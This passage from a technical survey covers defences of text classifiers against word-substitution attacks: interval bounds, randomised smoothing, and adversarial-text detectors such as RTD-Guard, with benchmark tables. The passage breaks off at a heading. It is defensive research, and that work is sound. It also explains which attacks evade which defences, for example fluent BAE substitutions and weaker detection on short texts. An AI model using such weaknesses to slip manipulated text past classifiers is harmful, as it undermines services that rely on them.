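Interval bound propagation, first used on images, tracks the lowest and highest value each number in a network could take. Jia and colleagues applied it to word substitutions. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) applied it to synonyms and typos.

The method starts with a box around the embeddings of a word's permitted forms. If $S_i$ is the set of forms for the $i$-th word, and $\phi(w)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the embedding of $w$, the sides of the box are

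$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j$$

Take a review that consists of the single word "funny", with "humorous" and "comical" as permitted replacements. Suppose the embeddings are (0.6, 0.2) for "funny", (0.5, 0.4) for "humorous" and (0.3, 0.1) for "comical". The first number then lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and the second between 0.1 and 0.4. Suppose also that the classifier has one linear layer:

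$$s_{\text{pos}} = 2x_1 - x_2, \qquad s_{\text{neg}} = -x_1 + x_2$$

The positive score is lowest when $x_1$ is as small as possible and $x_2$ as large as possible, which gives 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2. The same values give the highest negative score, −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1. Since 0.2 is greater than 0.1, no permitted word can turn the label negative.

In general, if a box has centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, a linear layer with weights $a$ and bias $b$ produces values in the range

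$$a \cdot c + b \;\pm\; |a| \cdot r$$

Many networks follow each linear layer with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends of the interval gives the new interval. Jia and colleagues added rules for multiplication and softmax, so the method also works for LSTMs and for attention, the mechanism that lets a model weigh words against each other.

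Certifying a text takes about as much computation as classifying it twice, however many texts $B(x)$ contains. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds, while a genetic attack on the same reviews took over 3 hours.

The bounds are conservative. The score of 0.2 comes from the point (0.3, 0.4), which isn't the embedding of any word, and the lowest positive score for a real word is 0.5. If we add "amusing" at (0.5, 0.6), the classifier labels it correctly, with scores of 0.4 and 0.1. But the box then extends to (0.3, 0.6), where the scores are 0.0 and 0.3, so the certificate fails even though all four words get the right label.

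### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Further layers add to the problem, because intervals don't record how numbers depend on each other. Suppose two units output the same number $x$, between 0.3 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.3 to 0.3. The following layer starts from this inflated range and can widen it again.

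The ranges become useless in large transformers such as BERT. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, tried the method on BERT but reported the result as "N.A." because the bounds grow exponentially with depth. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, list one range-based method designed for transformers, DeepT, but rate its accuracy on large datasets as low and note that it can handle only small networks. Jia and colleagues certified 72.4% of SNLI's sentence pairs for a model with attention, but that model is far shallower than BERT.

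### Training on the bounds

A network with ordinary training rarely gets certificates even when it is shallow. The remedy is to train it so that the bounds stay tight. Let $L$ be the ordinary loss, and let $L_{\text{worst}}$ be the loss when the true label gets its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. Jia and colleagues minimised

$$(1-\kappa)\,L + \kappa\,L_{\text{worst}}$$

They began with boxes of zero size and widened them gradually. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. They also let the network learn to rearrange the word embeddings before drawing the boxes, so that a word's synonyms would fit in a smaller box. Without this step, they could certify at most 52.2% of the development reviews with a convolutional network, compared with 74.2% of the test reviews for the full method.

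Training on random substitutions raised the convolutional network's accuracy under attack to 35.2%, but only 0.3% of the reviews received certificates.

Training on the bounds lowered the network's clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%. By the earlier break-even calculation, the training raises overall accuracy if more than about 11% of queries are adversarial. The drop in clean accuracy can be much larger on other tasks. *S-GBT* reports that the same kind of training lowered a BiLSTM's clean accuracy on Yahoo's ten topics from 74.7% to 54.3%.

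The convolutional network labelled only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, a smaller share than the ordinary network got right on unseen ones, so overfitting doesn't explain its lower accuracy. Making it deeper or wider didn't help. As in Dong and colleagues' comparison of the box with the convex hull, a likely reason is that the training loss penalises errors at points such as (0.3, 0.4) that no text can reach, so the network has to ignore useful differences between words. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might recover some of the lost accuracy.

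The attacks that still worked were mostly on reviews the network had already classified with low confidence. Its confidence before the attack was above 70% for only 14% of these reviews, compared with 92% of the reviews on which attacks against the ordinary network succeeded.

### A limited number of changes, and typos

The boxes allow the attacker to change every word at once. If the attacker may make at most $\delta$ changes, this exaggerates the danger, and Huang and colleagues use a smaller region. Let $x_0$ be the embeddings of the original text and $p_1, \dots, p_M$ those of every version with one change. The region is the convex hull of $x_0$ and the points

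$$x_0 + \delta\,(p_m - x_0), \qquad m = 1, \dots, M$$

To see why this is enough, suppose $\delta = 2$ and one change shifts the embeddings by $d_1$ and another by $d_2$. Making both changes gives $x_0 + d_1 + d_2$, which lies inside the region because it is halfway between two of the corners, $x_0 + 2d_1$ and $x_0 + 2d_2$. The method computes the first layer's output at each corner, takes the lowest and highest values, and uses ordinary intervals from there on.

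The same construction works for typos if the network reads characters. The short sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 versions with up to three typos, if each typo replaces a character with one from a nearby key. Huang and colleagues trained shallow convolutional networks against three changes and tested them against up to six. They report little loss of clean accuracy, whereas RobEn, which defends against a typo in every word, lost about ten points.

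### Bounds on derivatives

Another way to limit the scores is to limit how quickly they change. The matrix $M$ in Bouri and Saoud's sensitivity penalty does this for the first derivatives. *S-GBT* adds a table $T$ of limits on the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. If an alteration shifts the inputs by $\delta$, then each output $F_i$ satisfies

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

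A text gets a certificate if the lower bound on the true label's score, across all allowed substitutions, is higher than the upper bound on every other label's score.

The inequality is correct, but $M$ already limits the sensitivity at every possible input, so the first sum is a valid bound on its own. The second sum is positive, so adding it only makes the bound looser. The second derivatives would help if the first sum used the sensitivity at $x$, which may be far below the limit. As it stands, any benefit of $T$ has to come from training, where penalising its entries makes the network smoother.

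Training with both penalties had these effects on clean accuracy:

| | IMDB: ordinary | IMDB: *S-GBT* | Yahoo: ordinary | Yahoo: *S-GBT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 89.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 63.3% |
| BiLSTM | 89.1% | 88.4% | 74.7% | 66.4% |

*S-GBT* also reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for the convolutional network on Yahoo, but this is the network's accuracy under a particle swarm attack on 1,000 texts that it had labelled correctly beforehand. Its certified accuracy over all texts can't exceed its clean accuracy of 63.3%, and its accuracy under the attack over all texts is about 57%. The paper doesn't give the share of texts for which the inequality proves that the label can't change, so the network's certified accuracy is unknown.

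### Text of any length

Networks that read one token at a time can lose precision with every token as well as with every layer. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, asked when interval bounds remain useful however much text comes before the document. They mainly studied state-space models such as Mamba, which store what they have read in a memory of fixed size. Each number $h$ in the memory changes according to

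$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t$$

where $a_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value remains, and $u_t$ comes from the new token. Suppose $a_t$ is always 0.9 and $u_t$ is uncertain by ±0.1. If $h$ is uncertain by $\pm r$, then after the next token it is uncertain by $\pm(0.9r + 0.1)$. Starting from zero, this rises towards ±1 and never exceeds it, so the bound stays useful at any length.

By contrast, the intervals for LSTMs and a similar network, the GRU, can keep growing even while the real memory settles down. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, interval bounds could not certify either network against even a tiny shift to one token's embedding 128 tokens before the end.

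They then trained small two-layer networks on IMDB using interval bounds, with up to eight replacements per word. They measured certified accuracy on the reviews alone and with neutral text added in front, where the attacker could also replace words. The table includes every run of Mamba and of a simpler state-space model, S4D. All three GRU runs gave the same result.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified: review alone | Certified: after 4,096 tokens | Certified: after unlimited text |
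|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, run 1 | 57.2% | 42.4% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Mamba, run 2 | 51.9% | 50.0% | 22.2% | 9.2% |
| Mamba, run 3 | 76.1% | 50.3% | 17.4% | 1.4% |
| S4D, run 1 | 75.7% | 40.2% | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| S4D, run 2 | 51.4% | 47.8% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| S4D, run 3 | 65.6% | 39.4% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| GRU | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% |

The GRU gave every review the same label. No substitution can change its output, so every correct answer gets a certificate, and its certified share and clean accuracy both equal the share of reviews with that label. The second runs of Mamba and S4D also gave nearly every review the same label. Xie and Alanwar write that the certified share of these near-constant networks stays close to their clean accuracy at every length. This is true of the S4D run, but the Mamba run's certified share fell to 9.2%.

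On reviews alone, Mamba's second and third runs have almost the same certified accuracy, although one has clean accuracy close to chance and the other classifies 76.1% of clean reviews correctly. Averaging also hides this difference, since Mamba's mean clean accuracy over the three runs is 61.7%, which does not match any single run.

Mamba lost its certificates on long text partly because its training loss covered at most 512 tokens. A memory that changes very slowly accumulates little uncertainty over that length, so slowing the memory lowers the loss, but the uncertainty still appears further into the text.

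In a second study, Xie and Alanwar trained models with a loss that covers any number of repetitions of a preceding passage, and limited how long the models' memory could last. A simplified GRU reached 83.7% clean accuracy, compared with 86.0% after ordinary training, and had certificates for any number of repetitions on 72.2% of reviews. Two of three Mamba runs fell below 78% clean accuracy. The certificates cover synonym swaps within a repeated passage. No review had a certificate when the attacker could build the preceding text freely from just eight tokens.

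### A vote over random synonym swaps

Randomised smoothing classifies many random variations of a text and outputs the most common label. *SAFER* creates the variations by replacing each word $w$ with a random member of a set $P_w$ of similar words. Smoothing needs only the classifier's outputs, so *SAFER* works with BERT.

The guarantee depends on how much these sets overlap. If "funny" and "comical" have the same set, then swapping one for the other makes no difference to the random variations, and the vote stays the same. If the two sets share 90% of their words, the swap can move any label's share of the vote by at most 10 percentage points. For a word $w$ with synonyms $S_w$, the smallest overlap is

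$$q_w = \min_{w' \in S_w} \frac{|P_w \cap P_{w'}|}{|P_w|}$$

An attacker who may replace every word can move a label's share by at most

$$Q = 1 - \prod_i q_{w_i}$$

The true label could lose $Q$ while another label gains $Q$. Writing $g(x, c)$ for the share of variations that get label $c$, a text therefore has a certificate if

$$g(x, y) - g(x, c) > 2Q \quad \text{for every other label } c$$

Suppose a text has three replaceable words with overlaps of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. Their product is 0.81, so $Q$ is 0.19 and the true label needs a lead of 38 percentage points. A vote of 80% to 20% is enough, but 65% to 35% is not.

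Long texts need much larger overlaps. With 200 replaceable words and an overlap of 0.99 for each, the product is 0.13 and the required lead is 173 points, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 100 points. If each overlap is 0.999, a lead of 36 points is enough.

*SAFER* gets large overlaps by following chains of synonyms. All words that a chain connects form a group. If a group has at most $K$ words, each member's set is the whole group, so the overlap is exactly 1. In a larger group, each word's set contains only its $K$ nearest neighbours from the group. The effect is similar to giving each group one code, except that the classifier sees a random member of the group instead of the code.

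Nobody can compute the exact vote, so *SAFER* estimates it by classifying 5,000 variations of each text. On a two-label task, it requires the lead to exceed $2Q$ by a further 4.6 percentage points to allow for sampling error, which limits the chance of wrongly certifying a text to at most 1%. These guarantees are statistical, unlike those from interval bounds.

### Why certified accuracy peaks at 100 neighbours

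*SAFER* reports how a convolutional network's results on IMDB depend on $K$:

| Neighbours per word ($K$) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

The difference between clean and certified accuracy is the share of reviews that the classifier labels correctly but can't certify. It shrinks as $K$ grows because the sets overlap more. When $K$ rises from 20 to 100 neighbours, the difference falls by 16 points and clean accuracy falls by 0.4 points, so certified accuracy rises. From 100 to 250, the difference falls by another 2.1 points, but clean accuracy falls by 3.3 points, so certified accuracy drops.

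Clean accuracy falls because a chain of synonyms can connect words with very different meanings. Jia and colleagues followed such chains through their own vocabulary of 50,000 words and found that 19,122 words fell into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". *SAFER* uses a different synonym list, but with 1,000 neighbours per word, its random swaps probably reverse the sentiment of some reviews too.

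The best number of neighbours, $K$, depends on what share of queries are adversarial. Using certified accuracy as a proxy for robust accuracy, raising $K$ from 50 to 100 is worthwhile when more than about 9% of queries are adversarial. Raising it beyond 100 lowers both clean and certified accuracy.

With BERT, *SAFER* certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. A certified review is also classified correctly without an attack, so the defence's clean accuracy must be at least 87.35%, compared with 91% for ordinary BERT. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels instead of two, it certified only 24.92% using a convolutional network, still well above the 14.00% for Jia and colleagues' method.

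### Hiding words, adding noise and other variations

RanMASK hides a random selection of words in each variation instead of replacing them. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to search ranking, explains that few variations will contain all the words an attacker has changed. Many contain none of them, and these are identical to variations of the original text. If all but four words of a 43-word news item are hidden and an attacker changes five words, about 60% of the variations contain none of the changed words. If only half the words are hidden, that share is about 3%.

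Hiding more words therefore allows stronger certificates but leaves the classifier fewer words to use. Gietz and Kalita give these results for RanMASK on AG News. The last column is the largest number of changed words that more than half of the items can withstand.

| Share of words hidden | Clean accuracy | Changed words withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
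| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

The paper's own method, MaskPure, uses a language model to fill in the hidden words before classifying the text. It withstood at most two changes, with 94.0% clean accuracy, so hiding words without filling them in did better. Both methods replace one term in the certificate's formula with an approximation, so these numbers are estimates rather than strict proofs.

Hiding words would probably cost more clean accuracy on short reviews, where most variations would lack the one adjective that may decide the label.

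RanMASK doesn't need a synonym list, because its proof holds whatever the attacker puts in place of the changed words, including misspellings, as long as the number of words stays the same. *SAFER* also works with character-level networks, and certified 82.03% of IMDB reviews with one, but its certificates cover only synonym swaps.

Zhao and colleagues' method, CISS, combines intervals with smoothing. A small network first turns the text into a vector, and interval bounds give the greatest distance $\hat R$ that any permitted substitution can move this vector. The method then adds random noise to the vector many times and lets BERT classify the results. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the top two labels get shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the vote, the top label can't change within a distance of

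$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 1$ and a vote of 95% to 5%, $R$ is 1.64, so the text has a certificate if $\hat R$ is at most 1.64.

The intervals stay usable because they pass only through the small network, and BERT runs only after the noise is added. Training also pushes $\hat R$ below $R$, so the defender doesn't have to search for the right amount of noise.

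*Text-CRS* extends smoothing beyond substitution. It shuffles words at random to cover reordering, adds noise to the embeddings to cover insertion, and blanks out random words to cover deletion. For substitution, it picks close synonyms more often than distant ones, whereas *SAFER* picks each member of a synonym set with equal probability. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% over three datasets, using an LSTM and BERT.

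A guarantee against deletion isn't always desirable, since deleting "not" from "I would not watch it again" reverses the review.

| Method | Random variation | Edits that the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFER* | Swaps within groups of synonyms | Any number of swaps from its synonym list |
| RanMASK | Hidden words | Any replacements for a limited number of words |
| CISS | Noise on a vector for the whole text | Any number of swaps from a synonym list |
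| *Text-CRS* | Swaps, shuffles, noise or blanks | Limited substitution, reordering, insertion or deletion |

Researchers have also applied smoothing to large language models. *CluCERT* uses 1,000 variations of each input to certify the models' answers against word substitutions. It reports certified accuracy separately for each number of changed words, so readers can see how strong an attacker each figure covers.

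### The same method with different synonym lists

Published certified accuracies for IMDB seem to contradict each other. Jia and colleagues report 74.2% for interval bounds on a convolutional network, *SAFER* reports 79.74% for the same method, and Zhao and colleagues report 68.60%. The main reason is that each paper allows the attacker different words:

| Permitted replacements | Interval bounds | *SAFER* with BERT | CISS with BERT |
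|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | 79.74% | 87.35% | – |
| Up to 8 near neighbours, if a language model finds them plausible | 74.2% | – | – |
| Up to 8 near neighbours, without that check | 68.60% | 69.20% | 76.45% |

The language-model check removes words that don't fit the sentence, so dropping it makes $B(x)$ larger and certificates harder to get. *SAFER*'s certified accuracy falls by 18 points between the top and bottom rows. Its lead over interval bounds shrinks from 7.6 points to 0.6, even though *SAFER* uses BERT and the interval-bound results come from a much smaller network.

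The choice of substitution list also affects clean accuracy, because *SAFER* draws its random swaps from that list. With the eight-neighbour list on Yelp, Zhao and colleagues had to accept a drop in *SAFER*'s clean accuracy from 96% to 82% to gain robustness.

The training method also matters. In Xie and Alanwar's first study, which used a similar list, a convolutional network reached 82.3% clean accuracy but only 52.8% certified accuracy.

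### What a certificate leaves uncovered

A certificate shows that the classifier's label can't change within $B(x)$, but not that the label is correct. Researchers know the true labels of their test texts and count only correct predictions, but a service receiving a new query doesn't know its true label.

The service also receives the query after any tampering. If it certifies the text it received, all permitted rewordings of that text get the same label. These include the untampered original if the synonym list works in both directions, as *SAFER* assumes, but a list of nearest neighbours may not. If the list gives "funny" as a substitute for "comical" but not "comical" for "funny", a certificate for "a funny film" doesn't cover an original that read "a comical film".

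The correct label may also differ for some texts in $B(x)$. If the list allows "baffling" to replace "riveting", the certificate guarantees that the classifier's label will stay the same even though the opinion has changed.

A certificate covers only the texts in $B(x)$, so one for synonym swaps doesn't cover a typo, an added sentence, a paraphrase or a word missing from the list. This is why *SAFER* could do so much worse under TextFooler in Li and colleagues' benchmark than you would expect from its certificates. *SAFER* suggests adding a token for unknown words to every synonym set, which would cover replacements missing from the classifier's vocabulary. But that would make $B(x)$ larger and probably lower certified accuracy, as the eight-neighbour list did.

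## Detecting adversarial queries and the cost of false alarms

Retraining a classifier, rewriting its input or taking a vote over many variations of that input changes how it handles every query, including clean ones. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and only checks each query for tampering. If the detector doesn't flag a query, the service returns the classifier's usual answer. If it does, the service can reject the query, try to repair it or send it to a person. The detector affects clean queries only when it flags them by mistake, so the harm to them depends on its false positive rate, the share of clean queries it flags.

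### RTD-Guard step by step

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, built a detector from ELECTRA, a language model with an unusual kind of pretraining. One network hides about 15% of the words in a text and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives, and a second network learns to tell which words are replacements. A word-substitution attack leaves similar traces, so RTD-Guard uses the second network as it is, with no further training. (RTD stands for "replaced token detection".)

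ELECTRA gives each token in the incoming text $x$ a probability of being a replacement. RTD-Guard hides the five most suspicious tokens behind a mask symbol, which gives a second text $x^m$, and submits both texts to the classifier. Let $c$ be the label that the classifier gives to $x$, and $F_c$ the probability it assigns to that label. The score is

$$S(x) = \left(F_c(x) - F_c(x^m)\right)^2$$

RTD-Guard flags a query if its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. At the default of 0.09, this happens when the probability has moved by more than 0.3 in either direction.

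In one example, the classifier labelled a news item about a phishing scam as science and technology, with a probability of 0.97. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the label became world news, with a probability of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked almost all of the altered phrase, along with an unaltered "chief" in the headline, and the probability of science and technology rose to 0.96. The probability of world news therefore fell by at least 0.50, to 0.04 or less, which gave a score of at least 0.25.

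The method relies on adversarial texts being fragile. An attack usually stops as soon as the label changes, so the altered text lies just across the decision boundary, and hiding a few of the replacements can restore the original label. A clean text normally contains enough evidence to keep its label when five odd-looking tokens are hidden.

### Results at a 10% false positive rate

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on BERT classifiers, using a benchmark of clean and attacked texts from *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the share of adversarial texts each detector caught with its threshold set to flag 10% of the clean ones.

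| Dataset and detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News: perplexity | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% |
| AG News: FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| AG News: RDE | 95.8% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 92.2% |
| AG News: WDR | 96.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| AG News: GradMask | 95.4% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| AG News: RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
| IMDB: RTD-Guard | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
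| Yelp: RTD-Guard | 99.1% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 100% |

The perplexity detector flags texts to which the language model GPT-2 assigns low probability. FGWS, which Mozes and colleagues based on their finding about rare replacement words, swaps rare words for common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence drops. Both do badly against BAE, whose replacements tend to be fluent because they come from a language model. RTD-Guard catches 98.1% of BAE's texts, probably because ELECTRA's pretraining also used replacements from a language model filling gaps.

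RTD-Guard had or tied for the highest detection rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was TF-adj on IMDB, where RDE caught 98.7%. RTD-Guard took 35 seconds on 2,444 news items, compared with 9 seconds for the classifier alone and 384 seconds for WDR.

The test leaves out the benchmark's fourth dataset, SST-2, which has the shortest texts. Yoo and colleagues had found that RDE caught 96.6% of TextFooler's IMDB texts at a 10% false positive rate but only 66.1% of its SST-2 texts. The median SST-2 sentence has 16 words, so masking five tokens would hide nearly a third of it and might change the label of many clean sentences. RTD-Guard's results for news items and long reviews may therefore not extend to short messages.

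### Why masking important words damages clean texts

GradMask also masks words and monitors the classifier's confidence, but it uses gradients to choose the words that matter most to the current prediction. These are often the attacker's replacements when the text has been attacked, but in a clean text they are the words that carry the meaning.

In the review "A warm and funny film with a gripping plot", GradMask would probably mask "funny" first because it has the largest gradient. Masking that word alone has little effect, because the classifier can still rely on "warm" and "gripping". If GradMask masks all three, nothing in the review indicates a positive opinion, so the classifier's confidence drops sharply and the detector flags a clean review. Masking only one word avoids this but may leave most of an attack in place, since attacks often change several words.

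Zhu and colleagues found that GradMask's overall performance fell as it masked more words, mainly because it made more mistakes on clean texts. It did best with a single masked word in most of their tests. RTD-Guard's performance stayed level or improved as it masked more words, because ELECTRA ranks words by how badly they fit the context. In clean text, the worst fits tend to be names, rare terms and connecting words, which seldom decide the label. But some honest reviewers make their point with an unexpected word, and RTD-Guard may well flag their reviews.

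### Four other designs

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduces DISP, which checks each word separately. A BERT model trained on attacked texts flags the words it classifies as altered. A second BERT model uses the context around each flagged word to predict an embedding for the original word, and DISP replaces the flagged word with the word whose embedding is closest to the prediction.

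*Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) presents ADFAR, which adds a second output to the classifier's network to predict whether the text as a whole is adversarial. If it flags the text, ADFAR replaces rare words and a random selection of others with common synonyms, then classifies the text again. Unlike the other detectors here, ADFAR requires retraining the classifier, on texts that include TextFooler's rewordings.

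WDR, from *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022), removes one word at a time and looks at the classifier's logits. If $c$ is the predicted label and $s_k(x_{\setminus i})$ is the logit for label $k$ without the $i$-th word, then

$$\text{WDR}_i = s_c(x_{\setminus i}) - \max_{k \ne c} s_k(x_{\setminus i})$$

A negative value means that removing the word changes the label, which is common for an attacker's replacements but rare in clean text. A separate model, trained on clean and attacked examples, uses the sorted list of values to flag suspected attacks.

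RDE, Yoo and colleagues' own method, looks inside the classifier. Just before the output layer, BERT represents the text as a vector $z$ of 768 numbers. RDE compresses these vectors to 100 numbers, sets aside outliers among the training texts, and works out the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ for each label $k$. It then assumes that clean texts with label $k$ follow a normal distribution:

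$$p(z \mid k) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\right)$$

If the classifier labels a text as business news but the text lies far from the usual business items, RDE gives it a low value and flags it.

| Detector | Needs attacked texts for training | Needs from the classifier | Extra work per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | Yes | Nothing | Two more BERT models |
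| ADFAR | Yes | Retraining | A second classification if flagged |
| WDR | Yes | Scores | One query per word |
| RDE | No | Internal features | One density calculation |
| RTD-Guard | No | Scores | One ELECTRA pass and one more query |

A detector trained on attacked texts may miss attacks unlike those it has seen. ADFAR, trained only on TextFooler's examples, still worked fairly well against another attack. Its accuracy on MR's short reviews was 74.2% under PWWS, compared with 66.0% under TextFooler. WDR did poorly on short text in one independent test. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) tested it on equal numbers of clean texts and PWWS rewordings, so guessing would score 50%. With an ALBERT classifier, WDR correctly identified 94.0% of AG News texts as clean or reworded, but only 55.5% of short film reviews.

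### When adversarial queries are rare

Most of these tests use about as many adversarial texts as clean ones, but a real service may receive one adversarial query in a thousand. At that rate, 100,000 queries would include 100 adversarial ones. A detector that catches 98% of adversarial queries at a false positive rate of 10% would flag 98 of them, but it would also flag 9,990 of the 99,900 clean queries, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

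In general, if a share $a$ of queries is adversarial, and the detector has a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $r$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{a\,d}{a\,d + (1-a)\,r}$$

When $a$ is small, the false positive rate matters far more than the last few points of detection:

| False positive rate | Detection rate | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
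| 10% | 98% | 98 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| 2% | 98%, assumed | 98 | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 98%, assumed | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| 0.1% | 50%, assumed | 50 | 100 | 33.4% |

*The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) reports a false positive rate of about 2% for a detector trained together with the classifier. If one query in a thousand were adversarial, about 95% of the flagged queries would be clean, even if the detector caught every attack.

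At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the flags would be right if the detector still caught 98% of the attacks. But lowering the false positive rate means raising the threshold, which lets more attacks through. The detection rate at 0.1% can't be worked out from the results at 10%, so it has to be measured separately. This measurement needs a lot of clean text, because a 0.1% rate on AG News's 7,600 test items is fewer than eight false positives.

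Balanced test sets also inflate the F1 score, which many of these papers report. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. On IMDB under TF-adj, RDE's F1 was 95.0% with equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts but 73.7% with about nine clean texts for each adversarial one, although its detection rate was the same in both tests. The detector with 9,990 false alarms would have an F1 of about 2%.

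### Rejecting flagged queries

Yoo and colleagues suggest discarding flagged texts when the aim is to learn about a population, such as what customers think of a product. Losing some honest reviews does little harm in that case, unless the detector tends to discard reviews from one kind of customer. But in a service that must answer every user, rejecting a clean query is an error.

A clean query then counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector lets it through. Let $A$ be the classifier's clean accuracy. If false alarms are equally likely on correctly and incorrectly labelled texts, then

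$$\text{clean accuracy with rejection} = A\,(1-r)$$

A false positive rate of 10% lowers the clean accuracy of the classifier in the earlier worked example from 94% to 84.6%. A rate of 0.1% lowers it only to 93.9%.

False alarms may not be spread evenly, however. If they all fall on texts that the classifier would have labelled correctly, clean accuracy is 94% − 10% = 84%. If they include all the texts it would have mislabelled (6%), only the other 4% reduce clean accuracy, which is then 94% − 4% = 90%. The true figure is probably above the 84.6% given by an even spread, because detectors flag unstable predictions and a classifier's mistakes are often unstable. Reporting accuracy only on accepted queries would hide the loss. In the best case, the reported accuracy would be 100% even though the service had rejected a tenth of its clean queries.

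On the same 100,000 queries, the detector prevents 98 wrong answers at a 10% false positive rate but withholds about 9,390 right ones. At a 0.1% rate, it prevents at most 98 wrong answers and withholds about 94 right ones. When one query in a thousand is adversarial, even the lower rate brings barely any net benefit unless a successful attack does more harm than a refusal.

### Repairing flagged queries

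Repair usually does less harm to clean queries, because a mistaken repair often leaves the label unchanged. If the detector flags 10% of clean texts and repair turns a correct label into a wrong one for 5% of those, clean accuracy falls by half a percentage point. DISP did not change BERT's 92.3% accuracy on clean SST-2 sentences, and lowered its accuracy on clean IMDB texts from 94.3% to 93.8%. Averaged over five simple character and word attacks, DISP raised accuracy from 63.5% to 80.8% on SST-2 and from 85.7% to 93.1% on IMDB.

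Bao and colleagues compared repairing every text with repairing only the flagged ones. All the defended models in the table were also trained on TextFooler's examples.

| | MR: clean | MR: TextFooler | SST-2: clean | SST-2: TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 16.9% | 93.1% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial training only | 85.6% | 34.6% | 92.6% | 48.8% |
| With repair of every text | 85.0% | 72.8% | 90.6% | 82.6% |
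| With repair of flagged texts (ADFAR) | 86.6% | 66.0% | 92.3% | 73.8% |

Compared with repairing every text, repairing only those the detector flagged raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points on MR and 1.7 on SST-2, but lowered accuracy under attack by 6.8 and 8.8 points because the detector missed some adversarial texts. By the break-even calculation used for other defences, repairing only flagged texts is better when less than about 19% of queries are adversarial on MR, or 16% on SST-2.

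ADFAR maintained its clean accuracy even though its detector was not very precise. On 500 clean and 500 adversarial MR texts, the detector caught 84.0% of the attacks, and 90.1% of the texts it flagged were adversarial. It therefore raised 420 true alarms and about 46 false ones, a false positive rate of roughly 9%. Had ADFAR rejected the flagged texts, its clean accuracy would have fallen by several points.

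A bad repair can cause a misclassification, just as an attack can. Given "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior", DISP changed "funtny" to "silly" and "gbad" to "one", and the classifier labelled the positive review negative. Repair is also appropriate only if the original label still applies to the altered text. That is doubtful for BAE, because its rewordings often no longer fit their original label in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study.

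*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) introduces RS&V, which makes 25 copies of a text, replaces more than half the words in each with random synonyms, and adds up the classifier's logits across the copies. If the winning label differs from the classifier's label for the text as received, RS&V flags the text and outputs the winning label. The two labels match whenever there is no flag, so the output is always the result of the vote. The flag may help a moderator, but it does not protect clean accuracy, because the vote determines the label for every query, as in *SAFER*. The vote lowered BERT's clean accuracy only slightly, from 94.9% to 94.6% on AG News and from 76.7% to 75.8% on Yahoo, and raised it slightly on IMDB.

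### Sending flagged queries to a person

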